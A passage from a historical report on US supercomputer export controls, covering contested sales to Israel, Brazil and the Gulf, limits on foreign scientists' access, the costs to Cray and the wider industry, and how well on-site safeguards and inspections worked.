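| Three hours ahead, on a 1-kilometre grid, for defence against chemical and biological weapons | A 16-processor Cray C90, at 21,125 Mtops |

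The American armed services did their own forecasting on eight-processor C90s, rated at 10,625 Mtops, and considered them barely adequate. An $8 million Cray in 1993 was probably much slower. Its forecasts would have helped the Chinese forces somewhat, as any improvement in national forecasting would, but they could not have matched the ones American commanders received.

The Hong Kong machine, by contrast, was almost exactly as powerful as the C90 in the last row of the table, at 21,000 Mtops, and its inner grid of 20 kilometres was as fine as that of the US Navy's special forecasts. The Observatory's forecasts covered only its own region, but a public weather service would have passed them on to anyone who needed them. The cameras and clearances did not restrict this sharing. American reviewers seem to have accepted it, since Goodman and colleagues note that security reviews did not generally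 consider weather forecasting.

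## How were Israel, other buyers and visiting foreign scientists treated?

Israel wanted supercomputers for its universities, and later for a military site closed to Americans. Computers in either setting were much harder to safeguard than one at a weather centre. Israel was a close partner of the United States, but it had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had an undeclared nuclear weapons programme. American officials argued over its applications for years, and accounts of the arguments record how the agencies voted.

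### The first Israeli applications

By 1988 the Technion, Israel's institute of technology in Haifa, was trying to buy a Cray, and its American supporters had begun a campaign to raise $3.5 million for it. A fundraising sheet claimed that a month's work on the supercomputer would take more than eight years on the Technion's own equipment, according to JTA's *U.S. Administration Contemplating Not Selling Supercomputer to Israel*, a news agency report from about November 1989. Meanwhile, Technion scientists travelled to the United States and West Germany to use supercomputers.

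A State Department spokesman said officials were examining Israel's requests as carefully as those from any other country outside the treaty, and had not yet decided. The US refused the Technion a Cray because of the institute's research on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* dates the refusal to 1989. If that is right, the decision came in the last weeks of the year.

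Israel then looked for other suppliers, as India had done. MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1990) mentions reports of Israeli talks with Suprenum, a West German manufacturer. It also describes the 1984 arrangement with Japan as an agreement not to sell supercomputers to countries that refused to sign the treaty. This overstates the restriction, because Washington had cleared a Cray for India, which had not signed, in 1987.

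### The universities' computers

In November 1994 the United States approved the export of nine computers to Israeli universities. The two largest, a Cray rated at 5,225 Mtops and an IBM rated at 6,796, were for Tel Aviv University and cost about $2 million each. The other seven were rated between 1,071 and 1,421 Mtops, below that year's supercomputer threshold of 1,500, but exporters still needed individual licences for them.

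The Cray caused the most argument because the Technion and Hebrew University would be able to use it through the Inter-University Computation Center, a network that linked Israel's main universities. A 1987 study sponsored by the Pentagon had found that the Technion was helping to design the re-entry vehicle for Israel's nuclear missile. It also found that Hebrew University had supplied physicists to the Soreq nuclear laboratory, where scientists were developing the kind of computer codes needed for a hydrogen bomb.

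At the working level, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency voted against the Cray, and Commerce and State voted for it. The agencies also split over the smaller machines. The dispute went up to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where Energy changed its vote to support the Cray but oppose the smaller computers. Its officials reasoned that a university scientist who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to be caught using a small computer at his own institution than a large shared one. The National Security Council made the final decision, and Israel got both the shared Cray and the smaller computers.

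Israel signed an agreement to use the two large machines only for civil and educational purposes, according to Times Higher Education. Under the Cray's security plan, as described by the Wisconsin Project, Cray's staff would have access to the computer at all times, and high-level technical committees would oversee Israel's promise. The company admitted that its staff would not watch the computer constantly and could not disable it if Israel misused it. A Cray spokesman said that if someone ran a large, suspicious calculation, the US government would know and could ask the Israeli government for a copy.

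This plan relied on the Israeli government to cooperate when the United States had most reason to doubt that it would. If the calculation was for a government weapons programme, the government would have had to hand over the evidence against itself. The Wisconsin Project's account of the plan does not mention American inspections like those on the 1996 list.

Cray also argued that a weapons designer would not want to expose secret data on an open network. An American official who opposed the sale said that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Cray's argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, because colleagues might recognise a bomb code. It is weak for missiles, because the licence allowed aircraft design, which raised the same problem as in Bangalore. Even an expert could hardly have been sure enough that someone was working on missiles to justify a diplomatic protest.

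### A Cray for a secret site

The next Cray was for Israel's Ministry of Defense. It was rated at 2,625 Mtops, about half the rating of the universities' machine, and Israel's intelligence services wanted it to make and break codes. The US Defense Department had given Israel the money to buy it. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that the Subgroup on Nuclear Export Controls, a group of experts from five agencies, voted against the sale in October 1995. A Cray official said the machine "was going into a black hole". Because the site was secret, nobody could check that the Israelis were not designing nuclear weapons or missiles there.

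An American official said the vote followed US policy, which was to refuse a licence if the buyer's country was trying to build such weapons and the United States could not safeguard the computer. The policy exempted sales that were part of a programme between the two governments, but the Pentagon's money evidently did not make this sale part of one.

In late 1995 the Clinton administration's new export policy reversed the result, although the computer and the site were the same as in October. Computers below 7,000 Mtops no longer needed a security plan, so officials could approve the Cray even though no American would be able to see it. The ministry presumably still needed a licence, since only civilian buyers were exempt below that level.

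The Defense Department had voted against the universities' Cray in 1994. But *Fire Sale* (1995), a New York Times article by opponents of looser controls, reported that the department was now urging the White House to relax export controls for several countries, including Israel, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Computer | Vote by agency experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Cray for the Technion | Not reported | Refusal |
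| November 1994 | Cray for the university network, 5,225 Mtops | Three agencies against, two in favour | Approval by the National Security Council |
| May 1995 | Digital Equipment computer, 1,335 Mtops | Against | Approval at a higher level |
| October 1995 | Cray for the secret site, 2,625 Mtops | Against | Approval in late 1995, after the policy change |

By May 1996 Israel had asked to upgrade two of these machines. The defence ministry wanted to raise the Digital Equipment computer to 2,596 Mtops and use it at the secret site. The universities wanted to raise their Cray to 10,425 Mtops and move the computation centre to Ben Gurion University. Officials had argued over both computers, and within about 18 months the buyers wanted to double their power.

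### Brazil and the Gulf oil producers

IBM wanted to sell a supercomputer to the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer. Gary Milhollin opposed the sale in articles in The Washington Post and Wisconsin Academy Review, which describe Embraer as an arm of the Brazilian Air Force. Through its share in another company, Orbita, Embraer was trying to turn the Sonda IV space launcher into a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. In January 1988, Libyan arms buyers offered to pay Orbita's development costs in exchange for missiles.

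The New York Times' *Must the U.S. Give Brazil and Iraq the Bomb?*, another opinion article, published on 29 July 1990, four days before Iraq invaded Kuwait, says that the Commerce and State departments supported the sale even though the Brazilian team was also helping Iraq to build long-range missiles. That December, President Bush approved some computer exports to Brazil, with safeguards, and Embraer may have been one of the buyers. These accounts all come from opponents of the sale, but missile work would have been as hard for monitors to detect at an aircraft maker as at the institute in Bangalore.

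Sales to the Gulf caused much less controversy. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Arabian-American Oil Company in Saudi Arabia had bought an X-MP/14 before India did. Saudi Arabia had a supercomputer by late 1985, and Abu Dhabi was due to get one in 1986, according to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, but neither had a known nuclear weapons programme, and an oil company had an obvious civilian use for the machine. Under the 1984 arrangement, the buyers would still have had to keep out scientists from embargoed countries.

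### Soviet-bloc and Chinese scientists in the United States

American universities resisted a similar rule at home. The government had already tried to restrict individual visitors. In 1980 the State Department told Cornell University that a visiting Hungarian engineer could not attend certain seminars, and Cornell cancelled the visit, the Office of Technology Assessment reports. In 1981 Harvard refused a request to monitor visiting Chinese students, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985).

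In 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF) was spending $200 million on four university supercomputer centres. It asked them to sign contracts that barred citizens of China and the Warsaw Pact countries from the machines. University officials refused, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*. NSF then proposed that the centres instead agree to follow whatever policy the government adopted. The centres at San Diego and Princeton accepted, though Princeton's reserved the right to withdraw. Illinois and Cornell still objected, and NSF dropped the clause for them.

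Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, said that if the United States would not sell a computer to a country, it made no sense to let that country's scientists use one in America. In *Curb on Campus Computers* (Sanger, 1985), his colleague Donald Goldstein gave the example of Soviet scientists who had asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the effects of a nuclear war on the atmosphere. Goldstein said such work overlapped with calculating the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target.

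For the interagency meeting of August 1985, State Department officials set out three options for university and private machines:

- **No access.** The government would refuse or restrict visas. This matched Japan's practice and the conditions on exports, and spared the centres from policing anyone. It would also stop harmless research and might lead Soviet-bloc governments to restrict American scientists.
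- **No access, with limited exceptions.** The government would review requests case by case. Universities would get some flexibility, but officials would have to examine each case and the centres would still have to enforce the limits.
- **Indirect access.** Centre managers would screen and monitor visitors' programs. Some joint research could continue, but managers would have to make and enforce the decisions, including for users who connected from elsewhere.

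The officials warned that the United States could not keep imposing full restrictions on its foreign customers if indirect access was easy to obtain. They had some reason to worry, because scientists from embargoed countries had already used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours.

Participants at the meeting sent a team to consult universities, with "no access" as the starting proposal, rather than choosing any of the three options. Most agencies wanted a strict ban on access to the government's own machines, but the Energy Department and the White House science office withheld their support, saying that nobody had briefed them on the threat. The Energy Department had helped to negotiate the arrangement with Japan.

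The universities objected most strongly to acting as police. They also pointed out that the centres did no classified work, and that commercial companies leased time on supercomputers to anyone who could pay. Many academics doubted that a Soviet scientist would reveal a secret project by running it on an American computer, or could get enough time to finish it. In November 1985 the American Physical Society called the proposed restrictions "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom".

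Few scientists seem to have faced exclusion. John Connolly, who directed NSF's supercomputing office, checked the names of 700 lead researchers and found two who might be excluded, both Czech. He called it "a 1% problem", though two in 700 is about 0.3%, but his check did not cover students or visitors who worked for someone else.

On 27 September NSF's director, Erich Bloch, offered a compromise. The centres would keep the computers in locked rooms with staff on watch day and night, give intelligence agencies lists of users, and record each user's time to the millisecond. The manufacturers would keep the maintenance manuals. Soviet-bloc students could have small amounts of computer time for coursework if a professor supervised them. Foreign buyers had to accept some of the same measures, but Bloch was asking Washington to rely on American universities to enforce them.

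The dispute over foreign scientists' access seems to have ended without a published national rule. In May 1986, *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access Of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986) reported that the Pentagon had recently ruled against Soviet scientists using supercomputers in the United States. But NSF later drafted guidelines that would let foreign scientists use them, and it had sent these to the White House by April 1988, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Coalition Building Pays Off*. The issue came up again in January 2026, when the chairman of a House committee on China alleged that universities linked to the Chinese military held credentials for NSF's supercomputers (FDD, *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources*, 2026).

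### Did safeguards follow the risk or the buyer's standing?

For visiting scientists, nationality mattered more than their work. A strict ban would have stopped an Eastern European scientist who was using a Cray in Colorado to study comets in 1985. Technion scientists could use American supercomputers even though the US government would not let their institute own one. This made some sense while officials were mainly worried about leaks to the Soviet Union, but it did little against nuclear proliferation. Politics also affected which nationalities officials wanted to bar. Connolly argued for exceptions for Chinese scholars because the Reagan administration was treating China more favourably than the Soviet bloc.

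The clearest comparison among buyers is between the Israeli university network and the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Both had many users and did aeronautical research. India lost its second Cray in 1992 after a dispute over having the company's staff monitor its scientists. Two years later Israel got a much faster one, with Cray staff who would not watch it constantly. American policy had loosened in between, so this was not necessarily favouritism, and the Indian institute also received a supercomputer, from IBM, in 1994. The two large Israeli machines were rated roughly four to five times as high as that IBM. Israel's political standing may explain part of the difference, but the two countries may also have asked for different machines.

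The approval of the Cray for the secret site is harder to explain by risk, because the computer went to the defence ministry of a country with a nuclear weapons programme and American officials could not inspect it. But the rule that allowed the approval also raised the threshold for India and Pakistan, so it was not a special favour to Israel.

After Washington put an Israeli university on a trade blacklist, a former adviser to the Israeli government said American officials wanted the world to see them holding up Israel's nuclear research because they could not stop Iran or Iraq (Times Higher Education, *Accusation of nuclear arms link hits Israel*).

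The date of an application often mattered as much as the risk or the politics. Washington refused the Technion a Cray in 1989 because of its missile research. Five years later the Technion got access to the universities' Cray and an IBM of its own, rated several times as high as India's original X-MP/14. There is no sign that its research had become less sensitive, but computers of that power had become much more common. An economic officer at the American embassy in Israel told Times Higher Education that supercomputers were becoming a commercial matter and that the United States could no longer control them.

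## What did the controls cost Cray and the US industry?

The controls cost American manufacturers money in three ways. The government refused some sales and delayed others until the buyer withdrew. Manufacturers had to devote time and staff to licences and safeguards. Some customers chose another supplier to avoid the process. Most of the published figures come from people who wanted looser controls, and the largest figures cover far more than supercomputers.

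### Refused and abandoned sales

Cray's best-documented loss was the sale of a $10 million computer for Bangalore. Lisa Kjaer of Cray's Washington office told Auerbach that losing the sale was "very painful". Johnston's account of the case cites a statement that James Novakoff, Cray's manager of international trade affairs, gave to a House subcommittee on 24 May 1994.

Because Cray had already built the computer, it lost more than its profit. Cray Research's *Form 10-Q* (1995), a quarterly financial filing, gives a gross margin of 47.8% on sales and leases for the first half of 1994. At that margin, a $10 million machine cost about $5.2 million to make and left $4.8 million for research, marketing and profit. Cray recovered only the machine's value for testing spare parts. Cray would have lost less if officials had refused the licence before it built the computer.

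The Bangalore machine was still a small sale for Cray, worth 1.3% of the company's yearly sales around 1990. Kuttner put those sales at about $750 million in *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

Countries that needed strict safeguards can't have accounted for much of Cray's sales. In 1989 Cray made 61% of its sales in North America and 39% elsewhere, according to Stabile and Salamie's company history, *Cray Research, Inc*. The White House said in 1991 that "the bulk" of American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan. If "the bulk" meant at least three-quarters, all other countries brought in no more than about 10% of Cray's sales, or $75 million a year. Some of those countries, such as Australia, were close allies, so the countries that needed strict safeguards probably accounted for closer to 5%.

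This share covers only the sales that Cray made, and the controls helped keep it low. If they cost Cray three more sales a year at $10 million each, the loss would be $30 million a year, or 4% of its revenue. That estimate is generous for India and Israel, where the known losses between 1989 and 1992 were the Bangalore machine and the Technion's. It may be too low for China, which might have bought several Crays if Washington had been willing to license them.

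### Delay and paperwork

US applications for individual export licences took 54 days on average, and 5% took more than 100, according to National Academy of Sciences figures that Kuttner quotes. Japan's trade ministry took two or three days. The US figures cover about 200,000 applications a year for all kinds of dual-use goods, and sensitive supercomputer sales took far longer. India spent about two years negotiating each of its purchases, and the Wisconsin Project reported that five agencies fought for months over the Cray for Israel's universities.

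Delays did more harm to sellers whose products aged quickly. Luke Alexander of Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, told Congress in May 1994 that his company's products had an average life of 18 months. A 54-day wait used up a tenth of that time, and a 100-day wait nearly a fifth. Cray introduced the X-MP in 1982 and phased it out in 1989, so a two-month wait hardly mattered, but a two-year wait did, as the Bangalore sale showed.

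The official estimates of time spent on paperwork were small. Under the January 1996 rule, a buyer's usage logs and monthly reports would have taken about 36 hours a year. Exporters also had to record the buyer, performance, intended use and value for each shipment of computers of 2,000 Mtops or more. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated two minutes per export for these records, or about 33 hours a year for a company with 1,000 such exports.

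The exporter's staff at the site were probably a larger expense, though the Bureau did not estimate the cost of their time. Cray needed engineers at many sites anyway, so the extra cost was probably modest for a $10 million computer. Cray could also pass some of it on to the buyer.

Exporters also risked large penalties. In 1984 the government fined Digital Equipment several million dollars because it should have known that a West German customer would divert one of its VAX computers to Bulgaria. The company then needed individual licences to supply long-standing customers in Western Europe, and even its own facilities there. The regulations filled nearly 600 pages, and small companies could not afford lawyers who specialised in them.

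### Customers who bought elsewhere

Safeguards made American computers worse value for buyers. Kuttner writes that the software for recording who logged on, and why, used so much processing capacity and was so intrusive that customers began to look for other suppliers. He does not say how much capacity it used, but even 5% of the capacity of a $10 million computer would be worth $500,000. Japanese salesmen regularly told customers that they would face less red tape with a Japanese machine. Kuttner expected many to accept a slightly inferior machine for that reason, although American supercomputers still offered more computing power for the money.

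Kuttner's examples of companies that did switch mostly concern components. ICL, Britain's leading computer manufacturer, stopped buying semiconductors from a long-standing American supplier because it needed an American licence whenever it re-exported a product containing them. British Aerospace adopted a policy of avoiding American components if it could find another source. Both companies routinely re-exported goods, so a weather centre that bought one Cray and kept it would not have had this problem. Kuttner thanks officials of Intel, the American Electronics Association and the US Chamber of Commerce for background information, so his examples may favour the industry's view.

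A lost customer could be hard to win back. In the mid-1970s the American company Caterpillar had 85% of the Soviet market for pipe-laying machinery, and its Japanese rival Komatsu had 15%. In December 1981 the Reagan administration revoked Caterpillar's licence for a Siberian gas pipeline, and within a few years the two companies' shares had reversed. Caterpillar faced an embargo, though, which is much harsher than a safeguard plan.

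The nearest equivalent for Cray was India. Kjaer told Auerbach that Cray made a superior product, but "not superior enough to overcome" India's anger at giving up control over how it used the computer. Martin and Raghuram found Cray selling in India again in 1996, so the anger either did not last or did not matter enough to prevent sales.

### Estimates for the whole industry

The best-known estimate of what the whole export control system cost American industry is $9.3 billion a year, from a National Academy of Sciences panel in 1987. According to Kuttner, most of the loss came from trade with other Western countries, which accounted for about 90% of licence applications. Kuttner does not explain how the panel calculated the total, but he thinks it was too low because the losses were concentrated in the newest technology, where American companies had their greatest advantage. The figure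 is more than 12 times Cray's yearly sales, so it is little use for estimating the losses on supercomputers.

In 1994 the Council on Competitiveness, a group that favoured freer trade, reported that American companies had lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the remaining controls on high-performance computers. Johnston quotes these figures without explaining how they were calculated. That is about 19 jobs per million dollars of sales, while Cray employed about seven people per million dollars of sales in 1995. The council therefore probably used a standard multiplier that included jobs at suppliers and other businesses.

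The $640 million is almost as much as Cray's 1995 revenue of $676 million. Lost sales of traditional supercomputers could hardly have totaled that much, because the world market for them was only about $1 billion a year. If the figure is right, most of the losses must have been in workstations and other mid-range computers.

### Why did workstation makers lobby hardest?

A safeguard plan was tolerable for a $10 million Cray that came with its own engineers, but made no sense for a deskside workstation. A plan that cost $50,000 a year to run, for example, would equal 0.5% of the Cray's price but half the price of a $100,000 workstation. Workstation makers also sold far more machines than Cray, so a threshold that covered one popular model could hold up a large part of a company's exports. They therefore had much more to lose than Cray when their products passed 195 Mtops in 1993.

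A Sun executive complained in June 1993 that American workstations and personal computers were losing market share to Taiwanese and Korean manufacturers, which operated outside COCOM. Cray could not claim that its fastest machines were losing market share to such manufacturers.

The workstation makers had political support too. Johnston writes that the computer industry lobbied hard during the 1992 election campaign and throughout Clinton's first year in office, and that Clinton had significant support from technology companies in California. According to the opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing, Clinton wrote in September 1993 to Edward McCracken, head of the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, that he was "personally committed to developing a more intelligent export control policy". He announced the higher thresholds the same month. The administration said that American makers of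 personal computers and workstations could now compete freely in a $35 billion market, about 35 times the size of the supercomputer market.

Cray's interests differed from those of the companies that lobbied hardest. Around 1990 the chip maker Intel proposed that, outside the COCOM countries, a supercomputer should mean any machine with more than 25% of the speed of the fastest computer in commercial use. At the time, the threshold would have been about 500 Mflops. It would have risen automatically, so workstations would probably have remained free of controls, but Cray's best machines would always have exceeded it.

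The 1993 reforms did not satisfy the industry. Testifying in May 1994, Alexander objected to the use of Sun's exports as "pawns in foreign policy power plays". The tier system of October 1995 cut the number of individual supercomputer licences by almost 90%, according to the chairman of a later U.S. Senate hearing. Most of the old licences had therefore been for sales to close allies or for machines below the new limits.

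Opponents attributed the change to election politics. The Wisconsin Project's article in Yomiuri Shimbun said the Pentagon's leaders were doing what Silicon Valley wanted, and that Silicon Valley could help Clinton win California in 1996. The election may have influenced the timing, but there was also a technical case. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 Mtops to be widely available within two years, partly because companies were putting several fast microprocessors into one workstation. Johnston reports that most of Congress and the executive branch considered the 1993 reforms a success.

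### The case that the controls cost little

The article in Yomiuri Shimbun disputed that the controls were a serious burden. It pointed out that the Commerce Department denied fewer than 2% of high-tech licence applications and had already cut controls to a tenth of their 1989 level. Kuttner used a similar denial rate, 1% to 2%, to argue against the system. He implied that most exporters waited for no good reason, since officials approved nearly every application.

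The denial rate is a poor measure of lost sales. It does not count the Bangalore computer, because India withdrew before anyone refused the licence. It also leaves out companies that never applied. In 1989, for example, the German company Siemens agreed to sell $1 billion of personal computers to the Soviet Union, while the Commerce Department discouraged the American company Atari from applying to make a similar deal. The rate also combines sensitive sales with routine ones to allies, so officials could have refused every supercomputer for India and Israel without noticeably changing it.

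The argument about foreign competition is stronger. Even the American manufacturers later reported losing no sales to foreign rivals in tier 3. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce had told Auerbach in 1993 that the idea of the United States as the only supplier "went out with the buggy whip", but he was talking about supercomputers of every size, including cheap parallel machines.

Supporters of the controls used the same argument about India. They told Johnston that India had to build its own supercomputer because it could not buy an equivalent on the open market, so American companies had not given up a market to foreign rivals. But Cray still lost the order, even if no rival won it. India lacked alternatives partly because the accord with Japan required NEC to ask for similar safeguards.

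Some supporters of the controls thought the cost was irrelevant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and these supporters argued that this duty applied even if someone else would sell the computer. They also thought the United States had to accept some losses while it persuaded other countries to follow. In 1978 the United States began to require international inspections as a condition of its nuclear exports, and European and Russian suppliers took 12 years to adopt the policy. For supercomputers, the main rival had agreed to similar rules in 1984, so American manufacturers had less to fear from US controls.

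The supporters knew this argument had little appeal in Washington. One of them told Johnston that at most 1% of Congress supported controls that other countries did not share, and "competitiveness wins the rest".

### What else hurt Cray?

Cray lost $14.9 million in 1992 and $226.4 million in 1995. In early 1996 it agreed to be bought by Silicon Graphics for $739 million. Export controls can explain only a small part of this decline.

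Weaker government spending was a larger problem. Stabile and Salamie report that governments bought 31% of Cray's output in 1989, and that government-funded universities and research centres were also important customers. When the Cold War ended, many of these buyers cut their budgets or stopped increasing them. If government orders had fallen by a quarter, Cray would have lost almost 8% of its sales, about twice the loss from three blocked exports a year.

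Microprocessors did even more damage. *Supercomputers going cheep* (Kanellos, 1997), citing the market research firm International Data Corporation, reported that research institutions and large manufacturers were increasingly buying microprocessor-based machines for somewhat over $100,000, while the average supercomputer cost more than $5 million. By the firm's figures, the supercomputer market shrank from about $1 billion a year to $561 million in 1996, when makers sold only 109 machines.

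Cray's share of that market fell from 80% in 1991 to 74% in 1993 and 52% in 1996. If the market was still worth $1 billion in 1993, Cray's sales fell from about $740 million that year to about $290 million in 1996. With a constant 74% share, they would still have fallen to about $415 million, so the shrinking market reduced Cray's sales more than the loss of share to rivals did. These figures exclude Cray's income from services and from cheaper computers.

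NEC gained much of the share that Cray lost, rising from about 4.5% in 1993 to 19% in 1996. NEC was also winning customers in the United States, where export controls did not apply, so its gain is not clear evidence that the controls drove customers to Japan. In May 1996 the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which had bought Cray's first computer, chose NEC to supply four large supercomputers. Cray complained that NEC and Fujitsu were selling computers for a fifth to a half of what they cost to develop. A Commerce Department investigation largely supported Cray, though NEC denied the charge, and the purchase went on hold.

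Washington had protected Cray from Japanese competition at home before. Clemmitt reported in *Livermore's Purchase Of Japanese Supercomputer Is Blocked* that Congress dropped a measure that would have let Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, buy an NEC supercomputer. Members feared such purchases would hurt American manufacturers.

Some of Cray's trouble came from its own projects and products. It spent nearly $50 million on a new supercomputer in the mid-1980s and then cancelled it, and the designer left in 1987 with 45 engineers. In 1989 Cray Research moved another expensive project into a separate company under Seymour Cray, the founder of Cray Research. In the first half of 1995, Cray Research's revenue fell by $194 million, or 41.7%, compared with a year earlier. It blamed this mainly on a gap between two generations of its largest machines. It was also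 selling more small systems, at lower prices and with smaller margins.

The timing also counts against export controls as the main cause. Cray's revenue fell fastest after the government raised the supercomputer threshold in February 1994. Cray had still found new customers abroad under the stricter rules, and its installed systems grew from 262 in 20 countries in 1990 to 758 in 37 countries in 1995. Many of the new systems were small, so revenue did not keep pace with the number installed.

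A few extra sales could still have mattered in a bad year. At Cray's early 1994 profit margins, selling three more $10 million computers in 1992 would have contributed about $14 million, nearly enough to cancel that year's loss. To cancel its 1995 loss, Cray would have needed to sell about 47 more, which is over 40% of the number of supercomputers that all manufacturers sold in 1996.

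## Did on-site monitoring prevent misuse?

Successful on-site monitoring would have prevented the theft of computers or their parts and any use the licence forbade, or at least alerted American officials when either happened. The General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed the controls several times between 1994 and 1999 and reported no proven theft or forbidden use at a site with a safeguard plan. But officials seldom checked, and the lack of proven cases could also mean that inspectors missed misuse.

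### The engineers turned away in Delhi

The best evidence that the safeguards worked is a complaint about them in the Times of India in May 1992. According to Auerbach's summary, the newspaper objected to "American highhandedness" after aircraft and missile engineers had failed to get time on the weather centre's Cray for "urgent calculations".

The newspaper reported this as a complaint, so it had no reason to exaggerate how well the safeguards worked. The refusal was also strict, since some of the engineers were working on the Light Combat Aircraft, which the United States was helping to develop. Auerbach does not mention who turned the engineers away. If it was the centre's Indian managers, they were keeping a promise to the United States even though this hurt their own country's defence programme. If it was Cray's employees, the safeguards depended on having foreign staff on site.

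A scientist's recollection published by DRDO, India's defence research organisation, also suggests that defence researchers could not secretly use the Cray in Delhi. Arunachalam, the defence minister's scientific adviser, told him that the aircraft programme needed a supercomputer and that "the CRAY is not available to us". Arunachalam may have meant only that India could not buy a Cray for defence work. But he wanted to build a parallel computer instead, and India's main nuclear laboratory did build one. Both would have had less reason to do so if they could have secretly used the Delhi machine.

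The engineers had asked for permission, though. Their complaint shows that someone was checking requests, but a job run without a request might still have gone unnoticed.

### The one known inspection

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) reports that, according to State Department officials, American officials had checked a buyer's compliance with a supercomputer security plan only once. That check, in India, followed allegations of tampering. The State Department officials said there was no conclusive evidence of tampering, but that security measures had changed to address the concerns.

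They did not name the site. It was probably the weather centre, whose Cray was the only American supercomputer known to be running in India in those years. Indian accounts of the conditions there do not mention an inspection, so their account is the best sign that the United States ever made one.

"Tampering" could mean anything from interfering with the hardware to altering a log, and an inconclusive inspection does not clear the buyer. Still, someone raised an alarm, officials investigated, and the safeguards changed as a result, which is roughly how a safeguard plan was supposed to work.

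There was only one inspection, although officials had more than 14 security plans to verify. From fiscal 1988 to 1992, foreign governments gave the United States 543 assurances that an import would not serve specified nuclear purposes. All 12 from Brazil, one each from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and a few from India, South Africa and Taiwan were for supercomputers with security plans. Some of these computers may not have been running yet, since Brazil gave all its assurances in 1992.

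Supercomputer security plans were the only assurances that gave the United States a right to inspect. For other assurances, officials relied on the foreign government's word. An official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that verifying these could harm diplomatic relations by suggesting that Washington doubted the government's promise.

The clearest sign of a breach at a licensed site in India is IBM's unlicensed upgrade of the Bangalore institute's computer in 1997. If that computer had a safeguard plan, IBM was responsible for reporting violations while under suspicion itself.

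### Why was a supercomputer hard to steal?

According to Goodman and colleagues, Cray Research had just over 300 of its main machines and nearly 100 of a smaller model installed in the early 1990s. They came from a single supplier and took considerable effort to install, so keeping track of them was fairly easy. Workstation makers, by contrast, sold about 500,000 machines a year.

A Cray also stood in one room, so guards had few doors to watch, and a thief would have needed another site with enough power and cooling to run it. A stolen Cray would have been even less useful because it depended on the manufacturer for parts and repairs. This was especially true of the Delhi machine, which Ahmed reported needed heavier maintenance than later models. These obstacles to theft did not protect the machine's computing time from misuse.

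The best-documented diversions of the 1990s involved smaller computers that had no on-site safeguards. After the January 1996 rule freed most civilian sales from licensing, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally received 17 American computers. GAO reported that IBM's East European and Asian subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. The exporter had never applied for the licence that would have required a safeguard plan.

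### How often did officials visit?

After delivery, the Commerce Department could order a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that the goods had reached the buyer named on the licence and that the buyer was using them as agreed. Either embassy staff or a team from Washington made the visit. GAO's reports give these totals:

| Period | Goods covered | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1991 and 1992 | All nuclear-related dual-use goods | 56, including 8 in India and 4 in Israel |
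| 1995–1997 | Computers | 20 by embassy staff, and another 19 by teams from Washington in 1997 |
| November 1997 to November 1998 | Computers above 2,000 Mtops sent to tier 3 countries | 104, out of 390 required |

The last row reflects a November 1997 law in which Congress required a visit to every such computer. Inspectors visited 20 of the 29 machines in India, 21 of the 33 in Russia and 42 of the 82 in Israel, but only one of the 191 in China. The Chinese government would not allow visits to computers shipped before its June 1998 agreement with Washington, and most of the later shipments lacked a certificate the agreement required.

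Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed visits had favourable results. GAO found a separate case, still open, in which inspectors had discovered that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Visits could therefore catch a diversion when the computer had moved, but they could establish little about a computer that had stayed in place.

### What could inspectors find out?

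A favourable result meant that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its licence, or with the rule exempting it from one. Inspectors had instructions to record the serial number, look for upgrades, ask who could use the computer remotely, and look for signs of military ownership or weapons work. They also had to judge whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. Strict security was a reasonable clue at an ordinary company, but it was no help at the Delhi weather centre, where the Americans had asked for fences and armed guards.

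In the early 1990s the inspectors were poorly prepared. Embassy officials told GAO that they had no training in how a buyer might divert nuclear-related goods. The cables requesting a visit often left out the reason for it and the special conditions of the licence, so the officials could not check whether the buyer was meeting those conditions.

Some of the inspectors were citizens of the country they were inspecting. Until early 1992, a former employee of the Israeli foreign service carried out most of the checks in Israel without an American present. In Hong Kong, a local employee had handled all the nuclear-related checks for 17 years. There is no evidence that either was dishonest, but their own governments could have pressured them.

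Inspectors could also visit a site and fail to recognise a weapons programme there. In May 1989 officials from the American embassy in Baghdad toured a factory that wanted to buy a machine tool, and reported that its owner, the Bader General Establishment, was a reliable recipient of American technology. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that the factory had been a primary contributor to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The sale never went through and did not involve a computer, but it is at least as hard for an inspector to tell what a computer is being used for.

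Scientists at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. An expert could find out by studying the data inside it, but this would be expensive and intrusive. Commerce Department officials said that by then they no longer reviewed logs, though they might have in the past, and that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring a safeguard plan to be ultimately the exporter's job.

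Monitoring in practice fell far short of the conditions in the 1996 rule. Any deterrent effect those conditions had would have weakened as buyers learned that nobody came to check.

### Inferring the purpose of a program

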